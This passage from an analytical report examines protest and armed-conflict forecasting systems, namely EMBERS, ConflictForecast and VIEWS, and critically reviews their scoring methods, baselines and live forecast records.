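Dynamic query expansion was designed to find grievances that nobody had thought to list. It starts with a few words such as "protest" and "march", finds tweets that contain them, adds the most distinctive other words in those tweets, and searches again. The list usually stabilizes after three to five rounds. In 2014 the method picked up Venezuelan protests about a shortage of toilet paper.

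Another program merged the models' output. It discarded duplicates, and if a new warning differed from one already sent only in its date, by at most two days, it updated the earlier warning. If a warning lacked a city or group, the program filled in a likely value from past protests. It also replaced an improbable city with a nearby one where such protests were common. Some of the detail in the warnings therefore came from past protests rather than new evidence. The program also dropped warnings with low predicted scores. About 40 warnings a day remained, or more than 12,000 by March 2014.

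### One warning through the score

MITRE scored the warnings against its Gold Standard Report, the hand-made list of protests that Wang and colleagues later compared with GDELT and ICEWS. A warning matched to a listed protest could earn one point each for date, place, type and group. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a warning sent on 3 March 2013.

| | Warning | Matched protest | Score |
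|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba, Brazil | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Type | Employment and wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
| Group | Education | Education | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.09 out of 4 |

The type score gives a third of a point for forecasting unrest at all, a third for the reason and a third for whether it is violent.

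This warning had the wrong day, town and reason, but it still counted as a success. It also received the maximum probability score, because EMBERS had given it a probability of 100 per cent and that score depends only on whether a warning has a match, not on whether anyone protested in Curitiba on 10 March.

The lead time for the Matinhos protest was six days, counted to the first newspaper report on 9 March. The warning came five days before the protest itself. Under this rule, a warning sent after a protest could still count as a forecast if it arrived before the day of the first report.

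Each month, a matching program paired warnings with protests to maximise the total score, using each warning and protest no more than once. The warning and protest in a pair had to be in the same country and dated no more than seven days apart. An optional rule also required their locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Precision was the share of warnings matched to a protest, and recall was the share of protests matched to a warning.

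Without the distance rule, these conditions are very easy to meet in a country with many protests. Suppose there are two protests every day, and a forecaster sends two warnings for each day, choosing the city, reason and group at random. Every warning can be paired with a protest on the right date, so precision and recall are both 100 per cent. The quality score would be at least 1.66, with a full point for the date and a third each for the right country and for forecasting unrest. Precision and recall are therefore of little use for judging EMBERS without the quality score.

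HRL's team published a stricter test of its own forecasts in *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* (Compton, Lee and colleagues, 2014). According to a summary by Price (2015) under the same title, 45.9 per cent of the 2,596 forecasts made between July and November 2013 matched a reported protest on the exact date and within 100 kilometres.

### Results against targets and against history

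Ramakrishnan and colleagues report results for a single month across the ten countries, with an average lead time of 8.88 days, precision of 69 per cent, recall of 82 per cent and a quality score of 3.11. Results varied widely by country. In Brazil EMBERS warned of every protest, but only 45 per cent of its warnings matched one. In Paraguay all its warnings matched protests, but they covered only 65 per cent of the protests that occurred. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* gives a similar average lead time for civil unrest, eight days.

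The four-year review compares the system with IARPA's targets.

| | Month 12: target → result | Month 24: target → result | Month 36: target → result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 → 3.89 | 3 → 7.54 | 7 → 9.76 |
| Precision | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 3.0 → 2.57 | 3.25 → 3.1 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Probability score | 0.60 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.88 |

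EMBERS easily beat the targets for lead time and precision. Quality is the hardest measure to score well on by guessing, and EMBERS missed that target every time, although the gap narrowed.

In the 2014 results, the simple baseline model, which only repeats recent protests, had an average quality score of 3.0, matching or beating each of the other four models. The cascades model also scored 3.0, but it issued warnings in only two countries. Dynamic query expansion scored 2.97, the volume model 2.88 and the planned-protest model 2.76. Merging all five raised the score to just 3.11.

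The news and social media data helped most when protest suddenly increased. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS scored nearly half a point higher than a similar history-based model in months of major unrest, such as June 2013, and about the same in quieter months. Muthiah and colleagues report that in 2013 EMBERS issued almost twice as many warnings with a perfect score of 4.

### Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014

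In June 2013 a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off protests that eventually drew millions of people. According to the team's own review, EMBERS missed the start of the protests but then correctly forecast that their number would rise roughly tenfold, that they would spread to other cities and that they would involve the general population. Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025), published when the 2014 paper won an award, gave a less precise account, listing this "Brazilian Spring" among the events that EMBERS had successfully forecast.

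By then EMBERS had much more information to work with, because organisers were announcing marches on social media and in the press. About 68 per cent of the warnings came from the planned-protest model. Many protests also took place in cities hosting matches of the Confederations Cup, a football tournament. EMBERS issued a warning for Fortaleza the day before some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the stadium on 27 June. A day's notice is useful to a police force or an airline, but anyone who wanted to know whether a small fare rise would cause a national crisis needed the warning several weeks earlier.

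EMBERS did better in Venezuela. Protests over crime, inflation and shortages grew there in early 2014, when students joined them after an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal. The system detected some of the first calls to protest in the city, and correctly forecast that students would be involved and that the protests would turn violent. As protests spread across the country, its forecasts of their daily number were also close to the actual count. *Capturing Planned Protests* attributes the weaker results in Brazil to many of the protests there being spontaneous rather than planned.

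Even a close forecast of the number of protests gives little information about their size. Neither the warnings nor MITRE's list had a field for the number of participants, so a picket of fifty and a march of half a million each counted as one event.

Two later failures had simpler causes. In March 2015 about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. This time EMBERS picked up the start of the protests but did not forecast how sharply their number would rise. The team had recently replaced the software that interprets dates. The new program did not support Portuguese, so the developers had translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules could not handle phrases such as "catorze dias" (fourteen days). In Mexico, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest for 1 December 2014 but not the cities or the number of events. Protesters had been writing the date as "#1Dmx",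 which the software did not recognise.

### Why protests are easier to forecast than wars

Organisers of a large protest need publicity, unlike people planning a coup or an attack, who need secrecy. The team checked 288 protests and found earlier announcements of 225 of them, or 78 per cent, while 49 were clearly spontaneous. Announcements are harder to spot in time than to find afterwards. In March 2014, the planned-protest model forecast 51 per cent of protests, with an average lead time of about four days.

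Protests are also common. The ten countries had hundreds every month, while the Duke team's test of irregular leadership changes had eight cases worldwide in almost two years. EMBERS therefore had far more examples to learn from, and its developers could quickly see from MITRE's monthly scores what was going wrong. The high base rate also explains much of the gap between EMBERS's precision and the 7 per cent precision of the Political Instability Task Force's model across all countries.

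Forecasting spontaneous protests is closer to forecasting a war. People may be angry about corruption for years, and many fare rises and police beatings pass without unrest before one starts a revolt. Muthiah and colleagues concede that distinguishing the events that trigger unrest from those that don't needs further research. They doubt that anyone can forecast the start of a truly unforeseen event, such as the rise of Islamic State, though a model might track it once it is under way.

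### A forecast of a protest is not a forecast of its result

Between 1985 and 2011, 17 Latin American presidents resigned or were impeached under pressure from demonstrations, according to *Capturing Planned Protests*. But most protests do not bring down governments, and EMBERS's protest warnings did not indicate which would. Crowds demanded that the president leave office in Venezuela and Mexico in 2014 and in Brazil in 2015. Nicolás Maduro stayed in office, Enrique Peña Nieto completed his term, and Brazil's Senate removed Rousseff in August 2016, some 17 months after the march of a million. Even a perfect protest warning would have looked much the same in all three cases. The outcomes depended on parliaments, courts and armies, so forecasting changes of government requires separate models, like those built on ICEWS data.

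Journalists sometimes blur the distinction. Goodman credits EMBERS with predicting the June 2012 impeachment in Paraguay, which happened five months before the system issued its first forecast.

A warning may also change what happens. Muthiah and colleagues hope that governments will respond to grievances early enough for protesters to call off a march, and a good warning would then count as a false alarm. They accept that governments could abuse the system, but suggest that better information about what citizens want might encourage some dictatorships to negotiate a transition to democracy. This defence is weak, because the system supplies the date, city and group of a coming protest, which a dictatorship can use to arrest the organisers without making any concessions.

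### Forecasting with less social media data

Two of the five models used only tweets. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) notes that Twitter suspended free data access for researchers shortly after Elon Musk took over in October 2022. According to *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), the academic service that gave access to the full archive no longer exists, so researchers cannot collect the same data again.

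The EMBERS team had already tested what the loss might cost by removing one kind of source at a time.

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |

Without social media, the system missed many more protests, but its remaining warnings came earlier and were more often right. Their precision was 79 per cent higher, which is possible only if the full system's precision was 56 per cent or lower, so the full system must have done much worse in this test than in the results reported to IARPA. The effect also depends on the country. In Venezuela in March 2014, the planned-protest model had a recall of 36 per cent with news and blogs alone, and 69 per cent with Twitter added.

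Later researchers have mostly used data that are still open. In *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction*, Shukla and Sanghvi (2025) search only news articles for announcements of Indian protests. In *Spikes and Variance*, Timoneda and Wibbels use Google searches to forecast protests in the United States from 2017 to 2019, and report higher accuracy than earlier work with Twitter, event data or slow-moving country statistics. They tested the model on real protests and an artificial comparison group without protests, so its accuracy may not carry over to a daily warning service.

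*Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent* (Oswald, 2026) uses edits to Wikipedia pages on 48 contentious subjects, such as women's rights and censorship, to forecast protests in 93 autocracies. The edits alone predicted protests fairly well, but combining them with data on past protests usually gave the best results. The forecasts cover far more countries than EMBERS did, but each is for a whole country and month rather than a city and day.

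A daily system for Bolivia shows how hard that detail is to replace. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) used 386,884 news items from 2020 to 2026 to forecast whether protesters would block any of six major roads. It could not forecast for each road because more than 90 per cent of the headlines did not name one. For the next day, its best model had an AUC of 0.677 and a Brier score of 0.220, compared with a Brier score of 0.247 for a model that used only weekly and yearly patterns. Models that used the news generally did worse without those patterns. Roadblocks occurred on about 40 per cent of days, so a forecast of 40 per cent every day would have a Brier score of 0.24. The best model improved on that by only about 8 per cent.

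## ConflictForecast: using newspaper topics to predict the first outbreak of violence

EMBERS could rely on organisers announcing protests in advance, but few armed groups announce their first attack, so ConflictForecast uses less direct signs in the news. Each month it measures the shares of reporting on a country that concern trade, politics, terrorism and other subjects, and uses them to estimate the risk of violence. The economists Hannes Mueller, in Barcelona, and Christopher Rauh, in Cambridge, founded it.

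In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) are most interested in countries that have been at peace for years. They argue that policymakers already know a country just out of a war is at risk. A warning about a peaceful country is more useful, because preventing a first outbreak may also prevent the cycle of relapses that often follows.

### How a topic model reads the news

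The system collects articles that name a country or its capital in the title or opening paragraph. By 2024 it had collected more than 5 million, dating back to 1989. About 70 per cent came from BBC Monitoring, which translates local press and broadcasts, and the rest from the Associated Press, the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and LatinNews.

A topic model is a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same articles. Suppose one month's news about a country consists of three tiny articles:

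1. export, price, bank, price
2. attack, police, kill, attack
3. bank, export, price, attack

The model starts by assigning words to topics at random, then adjusts the assignments until they fit the articles well. Here, one topic would probably consist of "export", "price" and "bank", and another of "attack", "police" and "kill". A person might label them economics and violence, but the forecast doesn't use the labels. The first article is then all economics, the second all violence, and the third three-quarters economics. Averaging the three gives the country's shares for the month, 58 per cent economics and 42 per cent violence.

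The 2021 version had 30 topics and the current one has 15. Mueller and Rauh keep the number low so that topics don't adapt to particular wars or countries. This worked only partly in the 2021 version, which included topics they labelled "China", "Russia" and "India-Pakistan".

Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, news about violence pushes down the share of everything else. But ordinary topics can also shrink before anyone reports violence:

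| | Economy and trade | Politics | Religion | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 55% | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| Two years later | 30% | 45% | 22% | 3% |

A program that counted words such as "attack" would find no change in this invented country. A model that uses all the topics could detect the decline in economic news, and would raise its risk estimate if similar declines had preceded violence elsewhere.

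The real data contain both kinds of signal. Before outbreaks in countries with ten years of peace, the terrorism topic had nearly twice its usual share and religion also rose, while economics, trade, transport and international relations fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Mueller and Rauh (2019) found that justice, diplomacy, economics and daily life mattered more in forecasts for such countries than in forecasts for other countries. They also acknowledged that these declines are hard to interpret.

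Ordinary news can help to identify recovery too. After Angola's ceasefire in 2002, reporting on violence dropped sharply, but economic news took several years to return. A model that tracked only violence might have judged the country safe too soon. (Topic shares are still open to reporting bias, since they reflect what journalists choose to cover.)

### The hard problem

The system feeds a random forest the topic shares, the time since the country's last death from conflict, and the times since its last month with at least 50 deaths and its last month with at least 500. In the 2021 paper, an outbreak is a month in which UCDP counted at least one death, following a month with none. There were 2,112 outbreaks in about 56,000 country-months, a base rate of 3.8 per cent.

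The monthly risk varies widely around that average. It is close to 40 per cent just after violence stops, but 0.5 per cent after two years and about 0.2 per cent after ten. Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks occur within two years of earlier violence. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting an outbreak where there has been no recent violence the "hard problem", and test their forecasts on countries that have gone at least ten years without a conflict death.

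A model can easily score well without solving this problem. Consider a simple rule that flags any country with conflict deaths in the past two years. Based on the figures above, it would flag roughly 90 per cent of outbreaks and 22 per cent of quiet months, which gives an AUC of about 0.84. But it would be useless for comparing peaceful countries, because it would give them all the same risk.

Mueller and Rauh tested their models on 2005 to 2020, retraining them each month on earlier data only. The table gives the AUCs.

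| Predictors | One month ahead, all countries | One month ahead, ten years of peace | One year ahead, all countries | One year ahead, ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Across all countries, news topics do not measurably improve forecasts based on three simple facts about past violence. In long-peaceful countries, forecasts based on history alone are barely better than guessing, and adding news topics raises the one-month AUC from 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44–0.63) to 0.79 (0.71–0.86). These intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the topics contain information that history lacks.

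The evidence that news helps is weaker for longer forecasts, and ConflictForecast publishes forecasts for three and twelve months ahead, not one. A year ahead, the interval is 0.53–0.71 for history alone and 0.60–0.81 for history and news together, so the benefit of news could be small. News also adds little to forecasts of larger outbreaks, with at least 50 deaths in a month. In countries without such an outbreak for ten years, adding news to history raises the score from 0.83 to 0.86. Smaller clashes often come before these outbreaks, and the history model can use them.

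News topics predicted outbreaks of violence better than the slow-changing country statistics in the Political Instability Task Force's model. In long-peaceful countries with both kinds of data, topics had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for a set of predictors based on the task force's. In a similar comparison, topics also did better than the prices of 60 export commodities, which economists often study as a cause of war.

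The choice of algorithm also mattered. On the hard cases, adding conflict history to the topics lowered a logistic regression's score from 0.74 to 0.64 and a neural network's from 0.75 to 0.54, while the random forest's stayed at 0.79. Its trees can split on past violence first and then use the topics to separate countries that have had none, so adding the history does not prevent the model from using the news.

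In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues used two decades of detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of yearly risk factors. Even with this detail, their models were poor at predicting new outbreaks, though they reliably found places with persistent violence.

### The false alarms that remain

AUC is a poor measure of how many warnings are wrong. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* reports precision for forecasts of armed conflict in the next twelve months. Across all countries, precision stays above 80 per cent at a recall of just over 50 per cent. For countries with at least five years of peace, precision is only about 20 per cent, even at a recall of 20 per cent.

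The base rate in the second group is a few per cent. If it is 3 per cent, 1,000 forecasts for these countries would include 30 outbreaks. The model would issue 30 warnings, of which 6 would be right and 24 false. The false positive rate would be only 2.5 per cent, and a flagged country would be almost seven times as likely as the average one to have an outbreak, which is a real improvement on guessing. But a government that relied on these warnings would have no notice of the other 24 outbreaks.

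Mueller and Rauh give examples of both kinds of error. In Lesotho, the estimated risk rose sharply during the political crisis of 2014, which included gunfire in an alleged coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no outbreak. In Belarus, the model did not predict the violence of August 2020, and its estimate jumped only afterwards, when the country had a recent history of conflict. They count Tunisia and Cameroon as partial successes because the estimated risk was high for a long time before violence began. Such a warning could support a slow prevention programme, but it does not indicate when the violence will start.

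### Would prevention pay anyway?

Mueller and Rauh argue that even imprecise forecasts can justify prevention, because wars cost much more than attempts to prevent them. They assume that an outbreak causes $100 billion of damage and that a month of intervention costs $1 billion and prevents an imminent outbreak one time in four.

In the simulation, 16 out of every 100 interventions take place just before an outbreak, and these would prevent four outbreaks. The other 84 would go to countries where no outbreak was coming. All 100 interventions together would cost $100 billion and avoid $400 billion of damage.

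They also ran the simulation with interventions that work only one time in twenty. A government should then act only on much higher risks.

| | Works 25% of the time | Works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk needed to intervene | 4.7% | About 20% |
| Interventions per month | About 25 | About 10 |
| Total savings, 2005–2020 | $13 trillion | $1 trillion |

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), the journal version, repeats both totals. But neither success rate is based on evidence. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect of prevention in countries without a history of conflict, the countries their hard problem concerns.

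The simulation also assumes that an unnecessary intervention wastes money but does no other harm. This is a serious weakness, because most interventions go to countries where no outbreak was coming. If interventions provoked violence in 5 per cent of those 84 countries, they would start about four outbreaks and cancel out the four they prevented. Such harm is a realistic possibility. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that conflict risk rises after cuts in public spending, and cites research that links multinational investment in Africa to more violence.

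The damage figure is doubtful too. A single death counts as an outbreak, yet the simulation sets the damage from each outbreak at $100 billion. The World Bank estimated Syria's lost output from 2011 to 2016 at $226 billion. The simulation has about 25 interventions a month over the test period, and 16 per cent of them come before an outbreak, which implies about 750 correctly predicted outbreaks. At $100 billion each, these would cause $75 trillion in damage, roughly the world's economic output in 2015.

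Most of the simulated interventions also take place in countries that have recently had violence. A country with ten years of peace has a monthly risk of about 0.2 per cent, so its estimated risk would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach even the lower threshold. The estimated savings, in the trillions, would therefore come mainly from preventing relapses.

The 2024 paper improves on this by estimating damage separately for twelve stages of risk and violence, and by counting the later wars that a first war makes more likely. It estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries at war. These central estimates assume that policies work 5 per cent of the time and cost $3 per person a year, plus an amount that rises with expected deaths.

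Mueller and colleagues offer some evidence that policy can reduce violence. Deaths fell by 9 per cent after a government's budget balance beat the forecast by at least 1.5 per cent of GDP. But they warn that cause and effect are hard to establish here, and paying for such an improvement with grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya, far more than the assumed $3. They argue that the grants would have other benefits, and that prevention would be worthwhile even at $200 per person.

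That reply depends heavily on the estimated loss of economic growth. If that loss is left out and policies work only 2 per cent of the time, the benefits of prevention exceed its costs in just one of the two high-risk stages without recent violence. Prevention may well be a good investment, but the precise estimates of its returns deserve little confidence.

The largest figure has nevertheless been repeated most widely. ONE Data's *Conflict Prevention is 100 Times Less Costly than Crisis Response* reports that a dollar of prevention can avert up to $103 of spending on a future conflict. The $103 applies to countries with recent violence, and much of it is lost output and a monetary value for lives rather than spending. According to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*, the British Foreign Office funded a model that combines the forecasts with the costs and benefits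 of intervention, and now has access to it. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model* (2022), the report on that model, estimates the gains from more prevention at $26 billion a month.

### The current system and its live record

ConflictForecast now forecasts three outcomes for each country: any death, armed conflict, and the number of deaths per person. It defines armed conflict as at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, which is 5 deaths in a country of 10 million. It does not forecast invasions of one country by another.

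For each target, ConflictForecast publishes a "text" model, which uses only the news, and a "best" model, which adds past violence. The text model comes out in the first week of the month and the best model after the 20th, when UCDP releases new data. The developers recommend the best model for average performance but also suggest checking the text model for surprises in peaceful countries.

In a test on changes in the level of violence over three months, the text model correctly identified 82 per cent of 1,345 escalations, compared with 71 per cent for the best model. But it misclassified 48 per cent of the 21,344 cases without a change, compared with 13 per cent for the best model. It therefore identified about 150 more escalations but made some 7,500 more errors on cases without a change. One likely reason is that the text model has no information on how violent a country already is.

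Few of the published scores come from forecasts made before the outcomes were known. According to *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, only forecasts issued since the website's launch in July 2021 meet that standard. The national scores for twelve-month forecasts cover January 2010 to August 2022, so at most 14 of the 152 months come from live forecasts. The developers also chose the model's settings using data from the first half of the 2010s, which may inflate the scores for those years. The effect is probably small, because yearly AUCs did not fall afterwards. The forecasts for map cells have a high AUC of 0.97, but it is based on three months of live forecasts and includes places where fighting was already under way.

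Outside researchers have begun to use ConflictForecast's data. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025) presents an open-source forecasting framework and tests its models on data from ConflictForecast and VIEWS.

The live forecasts for Venezuela in 2025 show how the two models differ. The text model's estimate began to rise in August, when US warships deployed off the coast, while the best model's jumped only in October, after the first deaths. The team judged some of its other forecasts that year generously. It suggested that the United States' expulsion of South Africa's ambassador seemed to confirm a rise in South Africa's conflict risk, although no one died. The website offers its past forecasts for download, so anyone can check them against UCDP's records and count the hits, misses and false alarms since 2021.

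## VIEWS: a public system's live forecasts

VIEWS has a longer live record than ConflictForecast. Uppsala University runs it with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and they have published new forecasts every month since July 2018, each for up to 36 months ahead. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) explains that the system first covered Africa and added the Middle East in 2021. Country forecasts for the rest of the world came later.

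For every country and month, VIEWS gives an expected number of deaths and the probability of at least 25 deaths, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. For a map cell, the threshold is one death. Both figures cover only "state-based" conflict, in which armed sides fight over government or territory and at least one of them is a state. They exclude massacres of civilians and fights between militias or drug cartels, which VIEWS also forecast until 2021.

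This limit matters a great deal in Sudan. VIEWS forecasts for the country don't cover deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians. PRIO's *Conflict trends* reports that these deaths rose worldwide from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, and attributes the increase to the war in Sudan.

### How the ensemble works

Like ICEWS, VIEWS uses an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many models into one. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues) describes a version with 16 models for countries and 12 for map cells. Most of the country models are random forests of 1,000 trees, and many cover a single theme. One uses only the history of violence. Others use political institutions, economic and health statistics, recent protests, coups and elections, drought, or violence in neighbouring countries. Another uses the monthly warnings that International Crisis Group analysts write for the CrisisWatch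 bulletin.

The team trains each model separately for each horizon. To forecast six months ahead, a model learns how the data for one month relate to violence six months later. The team then tests the country models on a few years of data left out of training and gives more weight to the models that perform well. Conflict history mattered most for forecasts of the next few months, while economic and social statistics mattered most at 36 months.

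One model was trained only on onsets. It did poorly overall, because most months of conflict belong to wars already under way, but it was the best at identifying the first month of a new one, so the team kept it. Its influence is limited, however, because the models are weighted by their performance across all months. If, for example, this model has a weight of 5 per cent and puts the risk in a quiet country at 40 per cent, while all the others put it at 2 per cent, the combined forecast is 3.9 per cent, which few readers would take as a warning.

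### The first eighteen months

Hegre and colleagues checked the forecasts that VIEWS published between July 2018 and December 2019 against UCDP's records. The outcomes were unknown when the forecasts were made, but the test period was short. The team could score one-month-ahead forecasts from 18 releases, but 18-month-ahead forecasts from only the first release. Both the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve were roughly as high as in the team's earlier tests on 2015 to 2017.

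That is a good result in a field where data leakage has inflated many scores, because a leak would have made the live forecasts do much worse than the tests. But the team compared VIEWS with its own past performance, so the result does not show that VIEWS beat a persistence forecast. The period was also easy for any method that relies on history. The team described the expected pattern of conflict in Africa as "remarkably stable".

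In a separate test on 2016 to 2018, the original ensemble overestimated the risk in countries with recent fighting, such as Sudan, and underestimated it in countries without recent fighting, such as Eritrea. The revised ensemble did better on the same years, with a Brier score of 0.075 compared with 0.097 for the original.

A mistaken report from Ghana in UCDP's provisional data caused one false alarm by raising the forecast risk there. UCDP corrected the record, but VIEWS kept the original until the final data replaced it, so that outsiders could see what the forecast had used.

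The revised system's next forecasts covered 2020 to 2022, a period that was harder to forecast. The team predicted near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, rising risk in Egypt and Sudan, and falling risk in Cameroon, Burkina Faso and Mozambique. Its discussion of the forecasts did not mention Ethiopia, where a war in Tigray began in November 2020 and became the deadliest in Africa in those years.

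### Six and seven of the ten deadliest countries

In a December 2025 press release, PRIO wrote that VIEWS had "a strong predictive track record" because it had identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Picking ten countries at random would get about 0.5 right on average, so these scores are far better than guessing.

Persistence, which means repeating last year's list, is a fairer baseline. It scores ten minus the number of newcomers. Sudan and Palestine/Israel were newcomers in 2023, so the score for that year is at most eight. Lebanon was a newcomer in 2024, and Russia very probably was too, because Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region that August. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another model against VIEWS, counts 10,243 deaths in Russia between August 2024 and July 2025. The maximum for 2024 is therefore probably also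 eight.

Repeating the list would have done worse than VIEWS only if there had been at least five newcomers in 2023 or four in 2024. That is unlikely, since most of the other places went to countries with long wars, such as Ukraine, Somalia, Nigeria and Burkina Faso. The repeated list would probably have scored about seven in both years, one more than VIEWS in 2023 and the same in 2024. The claim is therefore weak evidence of skill, though VIEWS may still be better than persistence at forecasting numbers of deaths or individual months.

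### The forecast for 2026

The same press release listed the ten countries with the most forecast deaths from state-based conflict in 2026. Ukraine had the highest forecast, at 28,300, followed by Palestine/Israel at 7,700 and Sudan at 4,300. The forecasts for Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Somalia were between 1,700 and 2,000, those for Syria and Yemen were slightly lower, and Burkina Faso's was the lowest of the ten, at 1,200.

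The forecast of 28,300 deaths for Ukraine was less than half of the 59,600 already recorded there in 2025. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) later put the final 2025 toll of the war between Russia and Ukraine at 94,700 or more, including deaths on Russian soil. At that rate, the war would pass the forecast total in less than four months. The war continued into October 2026, when ACLED (2026) recorded 1,868 conflict events in a single week, so the forecast was very probably much too low.

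The ten forecasts total 51,600 deaths. Uppsala University's figures imply about 153,000 battle-related deaths worldwide in 2025, so the forecasts in effect predicted that the world's worst wars would become far less deadly. PRIO said that the model allowed for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would end, and that its forecasts "tend to err on the conservative side".

Our World in Data publishes UCDP's provisional counts for the first half of 2026, which allow a check of some of the other forecasts. The last three countries in the table were not on PRIO's list, so their forecasts cannot have been higher than Burkina Faso's.

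| | Forecast for all of 2026 | Recorded January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine/Israel | 7,700 | At most about 770 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | At least 1,552 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 177 |
| Lebanon | About 1,200 or less | 4,365 |
| Mali | About 1,200 or less | 568 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | About 1,200 or less | 545 |

(The figure for Palestine/Israel is an upper limit, obtained by subtracting Lebanon's deaths from the total for internal conflicts in the Middle East. The figure for Pakistan leaves out civilians.)

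By the end of June, deaths in Pakistan and Nigeria had nearly reached the forecasts for the whole year. The forecast for Palestine/Israel was much too high, but a persistence forecast, which assumes that past levels of violence continue, would have been even less accurate. UCDP had recorded roughly 14,000 deaths there between January and October 2025, and VIEWS made some allowance for the ceasefire that October. The counts through June may still rise, because UCDP adds and removes events before it publishes its final data.

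Lebanon is the clearest miss. VIEWS forecast less than a third as many deaths there for the whole year as occurred in six months. Iran was not on the list either. According to CrisisWatch (2026), Israeli and US attacks on Iran in February set off a war that directly affected at least a dozen countries. ACLED (2026) counted 1,347 deaths in Iran in the first 32 days, more than VIEWS had forecast for Yemen or Burkina Faso for the entire year.

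Wars like this one are particularly hard to forecast for a system that learns from past conflicts. VIEWS's data start in 1990, and wars between states were rare for most of the time since. Uppsala University counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. One of the eight was between Iran and Israel, so a new war between them was plausible by December. If wars between states remain common, drift will make VIEWS's models less accurate.

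The forecast for Sudan shows how VIEWS reacts to events. PRIO reported that the projected death toll had more than doubled in a month, which it called a sign of the "rapid deterioration" there. By then the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, had captured the city of El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians. The increase came too late to warn the people of El Fasher, though it was useful to anyone planning aid for 2026.

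### Why averages come out low

*Prediction of armed conflict* (Hegre 2023), a talk by the leader of the VIEWS team, uses an example to show how a single-number forecast can hide a rare but very large war. A country has 49 months without violence and then one month with 1,000 deaths. The predictors do not change over time, so the model must make the same forecast for all 50 months. Hegre compares four candidate forecasts.

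| Forecast for each month | Total over 50 months | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 0 | Exactly right in 49 months |
| 0.15 deaths | 7 | Smallest squared error after taking logarithms |
| 20 deaths | 1,000 | Correct total |
| 1,000 deaths | 50,000 | Exactly right in the month that matters |

At the time, the VIEWS team chose its models' weights using the squared error of ln(deaths + 1), to limit the influence of a few very large wars. The team found that only 87 of the 8,700 country-months with fighting between 1990 and 2020 had more than 2,500 deaths, while the median was 28. But Hegre told an audience that choosing weights this way was "not such a good idea". In his example, the measure favours a forecast of 0.15 deaths a month, or 7 in total, where 1,000 people died.

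The effect is also large in a war already under way. Suppose a war kills 6,000 people a month and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping before the forecast month. The average outcome is 5,400 deaths, but the forecast with the smallest squared error on the logarithmic scale is less than half that, about 2,500. This is because zero deaths is so far from 6,000 on that scale.

An ordinary average avoids this distortion but can still be a number that nobody expects. If a war that kills 72,000 people a year has a 40 per cent chance of continuing unchanged and a 60 per cent chance of ending at once, the average is 28,800 deaths. That is close to the VIEWS forecast for Ukraine, but in this example the true number will be either 72,000 or zero. An aid agency would do better to plan for both outcomes than for the average.

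For the country with 49 quiet months, Hegre suggests forecasting a 98 per cent chance of no deaths and a 2 per cent chance of 1,000. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* also argues that single-number forecasts are not very informative just before large-scale violence erupts in a quiet place.

### Ukraine, Sudan and Israel

Three wars that began or greatly expanded in 2022 and 2023 surprised many governments and are often cited as tests of conflict models. VIEWS made no forecast for the first, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion counts as neither a hit nor a miss. *Forecasting armed conflict in the Sahel* (Hegre, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a report dated 14 January 2022, describes a system built for Africa and the Middle East. Russia invaded six weeks later, and the team's next major report, at the end of May, still covered only those two regions.

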